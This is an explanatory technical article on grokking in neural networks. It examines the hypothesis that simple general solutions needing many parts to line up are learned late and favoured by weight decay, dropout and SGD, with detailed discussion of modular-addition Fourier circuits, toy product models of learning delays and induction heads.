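# Simple general solutions that need many parts of a network to line up, and how weight decay, dropout and SGD favour them

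## What the hypothesis says and the terms it needs

Grokking happens when a neural network gets all of its training examples right but keeps failing on examples it has not seen, and then, after much more of the same training, starts to get those right too. In most machine learning, a network improves on both kinds of example at roughly the same time, so grokking lets researchers observe separately when a network fits its data and when it learns the rule behind the data. One explanation for the delay is that the rule works only when many parts of the network fit together. On this view, training finds the rule late, and the standard techniques of weight decay, dropout and stochastic gradient descent favour it once there is enough data.

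Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained networks on tables of arithmetic, and the most dramatic case was division modulo 97, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round at 97 as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with about 400,000 weights on half of the table and held back the other half. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marked 5 as the number after 4, and the network had to fill in the missing entries from the way the symbols combined. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back half barely changed until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to get close to perfect.

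They chose the settings of that run to show how late the change can come. Long delays were typical only when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the time allowed. When the network trained on more of the table, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose nearly together. Still, the effect is easy to reproduce. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a simpler kind of network on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the 9,409 possible sums. It had every training sum right by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the rest at step 33,000. Across five random starting points, one run needed 212,000 steps to pass 99% and another had not done so after 400,000, so the length of the delay depends partly on chance.

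### How a network is trained

A network turns an input into an output through a series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that series. It produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The probability it gives to answer c is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all answers j, where z_j is the logit for answer j. The loss measures how badly the network does on the training examples. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer.

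Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Full-batch training uses all the examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch instead, so each step takes less compute but is a noisy estimate of the full-batch step. Many grokking experiments use Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

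Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and this matters a lot for grokking. Suppose there are 97 possible answers and the logit of the correct one leads all the others by a margin m. The loss is then

loss = log(1 + 96·e^(−m)).

Accuracy is 100% for any m above zero. But the loss is 0.50 at m = 5, about 0.004 at m = 10 and about 0.0000002 at m = 20, so training can always lower the loss a little more by pushing the logits further apart. The network therefore keeps changing after it reaches perfect training accuracy. In the division experiment of Power and colleagues, the loss on the hidden half rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, as one would expect if the network was giving higher and higher probability to wrong answers.

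A network that does well on its training data and badly on new data has overfitted. Large networks can overfit severely. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of a set of training images with random ones and trained standard image classifiers on them. One classifier, Inception, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives with ten categories. The random labels followed no rule, so the network must have stored the examples one by one.

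A memorising solution is a setting of the weights that fits the training examples individually and fails on new inputs. A general solution fits the same examples by a rule that also gives right answers on unseen inputs from the same task. Both have the same training accuracy, so something else must determine which one the network ends up with. Any such influence is called regularisation.

Explicit regularisation is something the experimenter adds on purpose. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. With step size η and decay strength λ, the update is

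new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × (slope of the loss).

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This creates a trade-off, since larger logits lower the cross-entropy but usually need larger weights. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows the trade-off in a toy task. A network was given strings of thirty 1s and 0s and had to tell whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s; the other 27 digits were irrelevant. Just before the network generalised, its cross-entropy on the training data rose slightly, because training was trading some fit for smaller weights. With too little weight decay the network stayed stuck on memorising, with more it grokked, with still more it went straight to the general solution, and with too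 much it learned nothing.

Dropout, the other explicit technique in the hypothesis, sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step, so the network has to work with different neurons missing each time.

Implicit regularisation is a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure itself. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), an early statement of the idea, reported results for networks trained with no penalty and no dropout. Test error kept falling as the networks grew past the size they needed to fit the training data perfectly, even when 5% of the labels were random. Nothing in the loss explained this, so the paper suggested that the optimisation itself had some regularising effect. Zhang and colleagues identified the preference for linear models, where SGD converges to a solution with small weights among those that fit the data. No one has an equally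 precise description for deep networks.

### The comment and its four claims

The hypothesis comes from a comment that Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, left on an internet forum in December 2022. The post above it argued that a powerful learned optimiser could appear suddenly inside a network through grokking. Chan disagreed because the set-ups that produce grokking differ materially from the training of large language models. Chan thought grokking was better read as a hint about learning in general, namely that simple general solutions often exist but "these solutions require many components of the network to align", and that regularisation favours them after enough data. Chan's examples of explicit regularisation were weight decay and dropout. The implicit examples were SGD and "slingshots", which are oscillations that can appear late in training.

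("Align" here means only that the pieces fit one another. It has nothing to do with AI alignment, and "line up" is the safer word.)

The whole statement takes three sentences, and Chan added that there was no time to write it up properly. Pulled apart, it makes four claims:

1. Among the settings of the weights that fit the training data, there is a simple general solution.
2. It works only when many parts of the network line up, so training finds it late.
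3. Weight decay, dropout and SGD favour it over memorising solutions.
4. They do so only once there is enough training data.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. For instance, weight decay might favour the general solution even if the network learns it late for a reason unrelated to many parts having to line up.

### Three meanings of "simple"

Chan put "simple" in quotation marks and did not define it. Papers on grokking use the word in at least three senses, and a solution that is simple in one sense is often, but not always, simple in the others.

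A solution can be called simple if its **parameter norm**, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is small. This is the natural reading of the hypothesis for weight decay, which acts directly on the norm. But the norm is an odd measure of simplicity because it describes the weights, not the function they compute. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, doubling all the weights and biases feeding into a layer of neurons and halving all the weights leading out of it changes the norm but leaves every output the same.

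In one sense, a solution is simple if it has **few active directions**, meaning that most of its weights are zero or that its weight matrices pass signals along only a few independent directions. This is different from having a small norm. A hundred weights have a norm of 1 if one of them is 1 and the rest are zero, but also if all of them are 0.1. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97 and replaced weight decay with penalties that favour few non-zero weights or few directions. The networks still grokked. With the penalty on non-zero weights, the network generalised even though its parameter norm rose, so a falling norm is not a reliable sign that a network has found the rule.

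**Short description.** The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. One line of code prints the full table of addition modulo 97, while a table of the same size filled in at random takes about 62,000 bits to write down. Of the three measures, this is probably the closest to what people mean when they call a rule simple, but it is also the hardest to measure. No algorithm can compute it in general, and as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out, it is not obvious how to extend the idea from programs to the functions neural networks compute.

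The size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on the length of a network's shortest description. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) removed as much detail from the weights as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed what was left. The compressed size of regularised networks rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. It stayed high in networks without regularisation, which never generalised. But DeMoss and colleagues found that weight decay does not guarantee a short description, because it only limits how large a weight can get, and a small weight can still hold a lot of information in its later decimal places.

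Pearce and colleagues found a case where the meanings of "simple" conflict. Their one-layer network for modular addition had one matrix of weights going in and one coming out. Even with weight decay, it did not generalise until they wrote at least one of the matrices as a product of two smaller ones. The general solution had few active components when they broke it down into waves of different frequencies, but the multiplied-out matrices had a large norm. So a rule can be short and use few directions and still be heavily penalised by weight decay. The size of the penalty depends partly on how the designer laid out the network.

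### What would count against each claim

The existence of a simple general solution is the easiest claim to support, since one example is enough to establish it for one task. A network that does well on unseen data with a solution no simpler than a memorising one, on any of the three measures, would be evidence against it. Failure to generalise is weaker evidence. Power and colleagues never got their network to generalise on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95% of the table, although the formula is short. The experiment doesn't show whether this small transformer has no compact way to compute the formula or training failed to find one.

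Generalisation can also come late in models that have no parts to line up. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers or circuits. A delay alone therefore doesn't show that parts had to line up. The need to line up parts may still cause the delay in transformers, while something else causes it in linear regression, but showing this requires looking inside the transformer.

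Another result that the hypothesis does not easily explain comes from *Omnigrok* (2022), in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued that grokking arises because training loss and test loss depend differently on the parameter norm. Training loss stays low once the norm is large enough, while test loss is low only in a middle range. Holding the norm at a suitable value nearly removed the delay on modular addition. The parts presumably still had to line up in those runs, but did so quickly, so the need to line up cannot fully explain the delay. Pearce and colleagues mention a rival explanation that does not involve parts: there may be many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it, so training usually finds a memorising solution first. In March 2026, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* still opened by calling the cause of the long delay unresolved.

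Evidence that adding a regulariser makes no difference to which solution the network learns would count against the claim that regularisers favour the general one. Grokking without a regulariser is not enough, because "favour" is weaker than "require". The million-step division run grokked without weight decay, and the networks of Manir and Rupa grokked without sampling noise, since they trained on the full batch. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Weight decay can make little difference on ordinary images. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Inception scored 86.03% on test images with it and 85.75% without. It matters a great deal on arithmetic tables, where Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other interventions.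 Dropout is the exception in Chan's list, because it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the general solution needs many parts. Dropout removes parts at random, which should harm a solution that fails when any part is missing more than it harms most others.

The last claim predicts a threshold. Below some amount of data, the regularisers should favour memorising, however long training goes on, because each extra example adds to the penalty for memorising, while the penalty for a rule stays the same. If networks reached the general solution from any amount of data, given enough time, that would count against the claim. On a task about composing permutations, Power and colleagues found that with around 25–30% of the table as training data, each percentage point of data they removed added 40–50% to the median number of steps needed. Removing five points would then mean roughly five to eight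 times as many steps. This could happen just above a threshold, but also if there were no threshold and the training time just grew very fast. Longer runs can't distinguish the two, because a network that hasn't generalised by the end of a run might still do so later. A better test is to start from a network that already has the general solution, remove most of its data, and see whether further training makes it go back to memorising.

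## Modular addition: what has to line up

To test whether the general solution needs many parts to fit together, we first have to identify the parts. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies them for a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. Lawrence Chan, the second author, also stated the hypothesis, and this network is probably the case Chan knew best.

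The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. The network trained on 30% of them, about 3,800. Each step used all the training sums, so one step was one epoch (a pass through the training data). Weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. The network soon got all the training sums right, but it started to get the others right only after about 10,000 epochs.

### From numbers to angles to logits

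The network takes a, b and an equals sign as input. An embedding matrix turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then carry information from a and b to the position of the equals sign, each giving some weight to a and the rest to b. The result passes through 512 ReLU neurons, and an output map turns their activity into 113 logits.

The embedding started out random. After training, it contained cos(wa) and sin(wa) for each number a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the network represents the number as an angle. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number turns the angle by 14/113 of a full turn. Of the 56 distinct frequencies, the embedding had noticeable weight on six, and the rest of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

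Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. The network only has the coordinates of the angles, but school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Every term multiplies a function of a by a function of b. This is the awkward step, because a network mostly adds. An attention head can multiply, because it scales the information from each position by an attention weight. In the trained network those weights were waves in a and b, so the heads' output contained products of waves. Two heads each made products at a single frequency. The other two mainly amplified all five frequencies, perhaps because weight decay kept the embedding small. The neurons made the remaining products, since applying a ReLU to a sum of waves also creates products of those waves.

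The output map then combines the two coordinates for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This equals 1, its maximum, only when c is the right answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of five such terms, one per frequency.

For example, 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the angle for 100 is 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. The angle for 20 is 54/113 of a turn. The two angles add up to 98/113, which is the angle for 7, since 14 × 7 = 98.

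### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. In the example, the wrong answer 15 is 8 places above the right answer, 7. At frequency 14, that moves it 14 × 8 = 112 steps around the circle, one short of the 113 in a full turn. So 15 sits at 97/113 of a turn, right next to the correct angle, and scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. Every other frequency has the same problem with some wrong answer, because 113 is prime. To put the right answer ten logits ahead, the network would have to multiply this one wave by about 6,500, which would take very large weights.

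A second frequency helps because it puts the same wrong answer somewhere else on the circle. At frequency 35, the answer 8 places away is almost half a turn off and scores −0.990. With all five frequencies at equal weight, it scores about 1.4 against 5. The strongest wrong answer is then the one 16 places away, at about 2.6. The right answer leads by 2.4, so multiplying each wave by a little over 4 is enough for a ten-logit lead. (The trained network did not weight its frequencies equally, so its exact margins differed.)

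The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the size of the task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered m frequencies drawn at random and given equal weight, for addition modulo n. They proved that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

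m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, four random frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance of a lead above a tenth of the maximum score. Doubling n makes the table four times as large but raises the bound on the number of frequencies needed by only about 0.5.

### What fails when a part does not match

Each frequency needs its own chain of matching parts:

- The embedding has to place the numbers on a circle at that frequency. Without this, the later layers have no wave to work with.
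- The attention heads and neurons have to multiply waves of the same frequency. The product of cos(wa) at frequency 14 and cos(wb) at frequency 35 does not appear in either formula for the sum.
- The output map has to read the result with waves of the same frequency. If it read the frequency-14 neurons with frequency-35 waves, the highest logit would go to the right answer only when a + b is a multiple of 113. That is one pair in 113, no better than guessing.
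- The waves also have to agree in phase, meaning where on the circle each one starts.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out the phase condition exactly, for a simpler network with no attention and with neurons that square their input. Each neuron adds cos(wa + φ₁) and cos(wb + φ₂), squares the total and passes it on through output weights cos(wc + φ₃). Multiplied out, this contains the term

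½·cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

The term peaks at the right answer if φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. If 500 neurons all meet this condition, their total at the right answer is 500 times what one neuron gives. If their phases are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically only about 16 times what one neuron gives. The square also produces unwanted terms, but these mostly cancel because their phases differ from neuron to neuron even when the condition holds. Extra neurons therefore repeat the same frequencies at different phases, which improves the cancellation.

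Anyone can write down these weights without training. Gromov also trained networks of this kind, and their values of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. At the same width, the trained networks were more accurate than the formula with random phases, because training tuned the phases to cancel better.

A neuron whose phases are slightly off still contributes, just less, so the phases can line up gradually. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived how this happens in a two-layer network that starts from small random weights. Each neuron begins as a mixture of all frequencies. If D is the phase mismatch at one frequency, the wave at that frequency grows at a rate governed by cos D, while its phases move towards a match at a speed governed by sin D. The frequency that starts out large and nearly matched grows fastest and takes over the neuron.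 So the network doesn't have to find the whole arrangement by chance. But the derivation covers only the early part of training, and He and colleagues mainly studied training on the complete table, where the general solution has no memorising solution to compete with.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested how well parts fit together by taking a part from a transformer that had grokked one operation modulo 97, freezing it, and training the rest of a new network around it. Embeddings from addition sped up learning subtraction, and embeddings from subtraction sped up learning addition. Embeddings from multiplication, which used all the frequencies about equally, held back both. Some mismatched combinations prevented grokking even with 90% of the table as training data. Frozen attention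 heads and neurons from a subtraction network even made it hard to learn subtraction again with a new embedding and output map, so a part that works perfectly in one network can be worse in another than an untrained part that is free to change.

### Removing pieces of the circuit

People can easily find patterns in a network's weights that play no role in its answers, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted pieces of the network and measured the effect on the loss. The intact network's loss was about 0.00000024.

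The output map could use 113 independent directions. Ten of them, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it with an error below 0.55% of its size. Keeping only those ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss. Removing the ten and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would come from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

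For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing all 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. That drop is tiny in absolute terms because the network already had almost every sum right, but it shows that the rest of the network's output did not help, which is what matters for identifying the circuit. The same test worked on four networks trained from other random starting points. Each used its own three or four frequencies, and deleting them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

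Switching off the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, so the network was confidently giving wrong answers. This is strong evidence that the circuit needs each of its stages, but weaker evidence about individual neurons, because many of them do nearly the same job.

### How the circuit formed during training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies in the final network, they could look for the circuit earlier in training, before the network generalised. They used two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed from the logits. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

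| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit formed gradually over about 8,000 epochs rather than all at once at the moment of grokking, and the ordinary training and test curves showed almost no sign of it. The coefficient of each of the five cosines in the logits grew smoothly over the run. Test loss dropped only during cleanup, when the network removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit on unseen sums.

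The two measures cannot predict when a new network will grok, at least in this form, because they use frequencies taken from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues suggest getting around this by calculating excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest. Their five networks, each trained from a different starting point, all finished memorising by around epoch 1,400 but went through the later phases at different times.

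The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both. In a run without weight decay, the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit apparently never formed. Gromov's networks, however, grokked without a regulariser, under plain full-batch gradient descent with a squared-error loss and about half of the table. Their weights began to grow at the onset of grokking. He and colleagues did use weight decay in their grokking run, and the weights still kept growing while test loss first fell, even as weight decay pruned the losing frequencies from each neuron. Weight decay can therefore help to build this circuit without the total size of the weights falling at every stage.

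### In what sense the solution is simple

The circuit is very simple in the sense that it has a short description. Five frequencies, with one coefficient each, account for 95% of the variation in the 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits across all the sums. A memorising solution can't be described as briefly.

The general solution also uses few directions, since the output map needs only about ten. But at least 433 neurons were involved, including 44 for frequency 14 alone, and most of the weights attached to them were not zero. So the solution does not have "few active directions" if each neuron counts as a direction. This may be why an L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights to zero, never produced grokking in these runs, although Notsawo and colleagues did get grokking with L1 in theirs.

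The number of frequencies a network learns depends partly on its architecture. McCracken et al. report that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every possible frequency. Networks with a trainable embedding or more layers learn far fewer, and the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. He et al. trained a network of the first kind on addition modulo 23, and its 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies. For a fixed number of neurons, covering every frequency also gave the correct answer its largest lead over the other answers. A regulariser that favours large logits from small weights might therefore lead to many frequencies in one network and a handful in another.

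### Other circuits for the same task

The trigonometric formulas are not the only way to add on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and called the method above the Clock. They found that networks with fixed, uniform attention used another method, the Pizza. It takes the average of the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction shows which slice of the pizza, and so which answer, the pair belongs to. The logit for c is then roughly

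|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the same as in the Clock. The first reflects a drawback of averaging. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average falls near the centre and its direction is hard to read. The advantage is that the network doesn't need to compute products, only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

Using several frequencies also helps a Pizza network, because two numbers on opposite sides of the circle at one frequency are usually closer together at another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a Clock network with three got 100%.

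"The Clock and the Pizza" shows that gradually turning up the attention can move networks from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock, and that wider networks need more attention before they switch. It also reports networks with perfect accuracy whose embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and fewer than 12% of the deeper ones did. So the Fourier circuit of Nanda and colleagues is one of several general solutions, and a network's design affects which one it reaches.

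Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed how different the Clock and the Pizza are, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025). They analysed all the neurons of one frequency together, in hundreds of trained networks. In both kinds of transformer, the input to these neurons had the same flat disc shape, and the phases followed almost the same distribution. Even a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues had the disc shape expected of a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

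This evidence is strong for the first layer of neurons, and it casts doubt on how much of the multiplication the attention heads do. It may not contradict the neuron fits of Nanda and colleagues, though, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe a neuron's input, which is a plain sum of waves, while Nanda and colleagues fitted its output after the ReLU, which includes products. On either account, the frequencies and phases still have to match from the embedding to the output. The non-circular networks remain unexplained, since neither account describes them in detail.

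### The learning rule changes the size of the circuit

The number of neurons in the circuit depends on how the network was trained. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, November 2026) compared learning rules, each of which combines a way of calculating every neuron's training signal with an optimiser that turns the signals into weight changes. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and were trained on addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based method, but the circuits differed a lot in size.

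With standard gradients, Adam and weight decay, the first layer's output weights were as concentrated as if they were shared equally among 154 of its 256 neurons. About 84 neurons were almost unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong signal, this effective number of neurons rose to 254. Training loss barely changed, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Applying the same rescaling to a network that had already grokked spread the circuit over nearly all the neurons within a few hundred epochs.

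They traced the effect to the balance between training signal and weight decay in each neuron. A neuron stays in use only if its signal is strong enough to counteract the decay. Adjusting each neuron's weight decay without changing the gradients spread the circuit just as well. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of signal to decay unchanged, the circuit stayed concentrated.

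Some learning rules never reached the general solution. Sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, fitted the training sums but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. So did two rules that send error signals back through fixed random weights. These networks still had a lot of weight in directions that did not affect the training outputs. In the networks that grokked, most of that kind of weight had disappeared, as one would expect if weight decay has to remove what memorising leaves behind.

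The concentrated circuit kept more than 90% test accuracy after losing 62% of its first-layer neurons, weakest first, while the spread-out circuit could lose only 20%. When Sager and colleagues removed whichever neuron did the most damage at each step, accuracy fell below half after 23 neurons in the concentrated circuit and 61 in the spread-out one. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how many parts the rule needs. The circuit needs an embedding, products and an output map that agree on frequency and phase, but it can work without many of the neurons that carry them.

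## Why solutions with many parts are learned late

The circuit for modular addition works only if its embedding, products and output map match. This slows training, because gradient descent makes only changes that lower the loss right now. While the other parts are still poor, improving one part hardly affects the output, so that part's gradient is close to zero even if the finished circuit needs it.

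### The delay in a product of K factors

The smallest model with this problem has K adjustable numbers, x₁ to x_K. Its output is their product, and the target is 1. With the loss ½(1 − x₁x₂···x_K)² and very small steps, gradient descent changes the first factor at the rate

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁x₂···x_K) · x₂x₃···x_K.

The bracket is the remaining error, and it is multiplied by the product of all the other factors. If five factors are all at 0.1, the gradient on each is about 0.0001. If four of them were already at 1, the gradient on the fifth, still at 0.1, would be 0.9, or about 9,000 times as large.

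Factors that start equal stay equal. While their common value x is small, the error is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

dx/dt = x^(K−1).

At this rate, x takes time ln(1/x₀) to grow from x₀ to 1 when K = 2, and (x₀^(2−K) − 1)/(K − 2) when K ≥ 3.

| Factors | Growth rate | Time from x = 0.1 | Time from x = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | x | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | x² | 9 | 99 |
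| 4 | x³ | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5 | x⁴ | 333 | 333,333 |

(The error shrinks as x approaches 1, so these are times to get near the target, not to reach it exactly.)

Most of the wait comes at the beginning. Five factors that start at 0.1 take 292 of the 333 time units to double to 0.2. Meanwhile the output rises from 0.00001 to 0.00032, and the loss falls by less than 0.1%. A plot of the loss would show a flat line and then a sudden drop, although every factor grew smoothly throughout.

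The delay depends on how many factors there are and where they start. Five factors that start at 0.5 take only 2.3 units. Only the small factors add to the delay. If two of the five are already at 1 and the other three start at 0.1, those three grow at the rate x² and take about 9 units, the same as in a model with three factors.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves a matching law for deep networks with smooth activation functions. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the rest start at normal size. The time to leave the first plateau doesn't depend on ε if r = 1, grows as log(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) if r is 3 or more, just as in the product model with K = r. Adding layers of normal size changes the time only by a constant factor. The proof assumes a squared loss, infinitely small steps and a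 target that correlates directly with the input, so it doesn't cover every task on which networks show plateaus.

### When the parts are vectors and matrices

A part of a real network is a vector or a matrix, and it has to point in the right direction as well as be large enough. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, built on toy models of this that Jermyn and Shlegeris had published in 2022. In the simplest one, the target is a table of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is a_i·b_j. The model has to learn two vectors, p and q, whose products reproduce the table. Gradient descent then changes p at the rate

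dp/dt = (b·q) a − |q|² p.

The first term pulls p towards a, in proportion to how much q already overlaps with b. The second term shrinks all of p, including the part unrelated to a. The equation for q is the same with the roles reversed. Two random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.1, so the shrinking dominates at first. The loss drops a little as the random content fades, then stays flat until the correct components of p and q are large enough to reinforce each other, when it drops again. This plateau doesn't occur when a single vector trains alone on its own target.

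This table has rank one, so one pair of vectors can produce it. A table of rank 10 needs ten pairs, and in the experiments its plateau was longer. At rank 100, which is full rank for vectors of this size, there was no plateau. A hundred random vectors span nearly the whole space, so every direction in the target gets some signal from the first step. The pairs also learn at different speeds, which smooths out the drop. So the wait in this model comes from having to find a few particular directions in a large space, not from having many weights. The modular addition circuit, whose output map needs about ten of 113 directions, should therefore be slow to learn.

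The last toy model was a simplified attention head made of four matrices, A, B, C and D, with no softmax (the step that turns scores into attention weights) and an artificial loss. The head works only if all four matrices are close to their targets. The gradient on A contains a factor that measures how well C and D together match their targets. With random starting weights, this factor can be negative, and then the gradient pushes A away from its target. The loss stayed flat for a while, then fell abruptly. Flipping the signs of any two matrices gives an equally good solution, which probably helps because one of the many solutions is usually close to the starting weights.

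In follow-up runs, Chan added weight decay to the rank-one model, and the initial shrinking lasted longer. With Adam, most of the curves looked similar, but the plateau came back at full rank in every run. Cross-entropy loss produced two plateaus at rank 2. These were quick experiments, and nobody fully explained the full-rank plateau. One guess was that Adam makes the vectors learn at more similar speeds and compete for the same directions. A plateau can therefore come from the optimiser, and its length is a poor guide to the number of parts.

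### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head in a language model that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Marie" again, the head raises the probability of "Curie". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information to each position about the word just before it. At the second "Marie", the induction head uses this information to find the word that followed "Marie" earlier, "Curie", and copies it to the output.

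The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this circuit appears in language models. In models studied by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words and word pieces) into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that every attention head received information about the previous token without the model having to learn that step. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This fits the product model, which predicts that supplying one part in advance shortens the wait.

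Singh and colleagues tested the same idea on each part of the circuit. They trained a two-layer transformer, built only from attention heads, on short sequences. Each sequence had two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture from the same class as one of the first two, for which the network had to give the matching label. Labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising which label went with a picture didn't help. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time because the network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one was right. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%.

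To find out what caused the wait, they used a method they call clamping. They fixed the output of some steps of the circuit at the correct values from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. In a toy model with three vectors, fixing one makes learning faster but leaves the plateau, while fixing two gives a smooth curve. The transformer behaved similarly when they kept a single induction head:

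| Correct from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Which position the first layer attends to | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
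| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |

The researchers concluded that three groups of steps interact: the first layer finds and passes on the previous item, the induction head matches it with the current one, and the same head copies the label to the output. Copying affected when the circuit formed, although earlier work had concentrated on the first two groups and assumed copying was easy. Adding more possible labels slowed only the learning of copying, while adding more classes of pictures slowed only the learning of matching, and both changes delayed the whole circuit.

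This is among the best evidence that the need for parts to line up causes the delay, because Singh and colleagues intervened on the parts during training. However, the network was very small, and several of its heads learned induction. Removing the strongest one from the finished network lowered its accuracy by only about 1%. A network with just one of these heads still learned the task, but somewhat later. The circuit needs at least one copy of each step, and extra copies speed up learning.

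### How a circuit gets started

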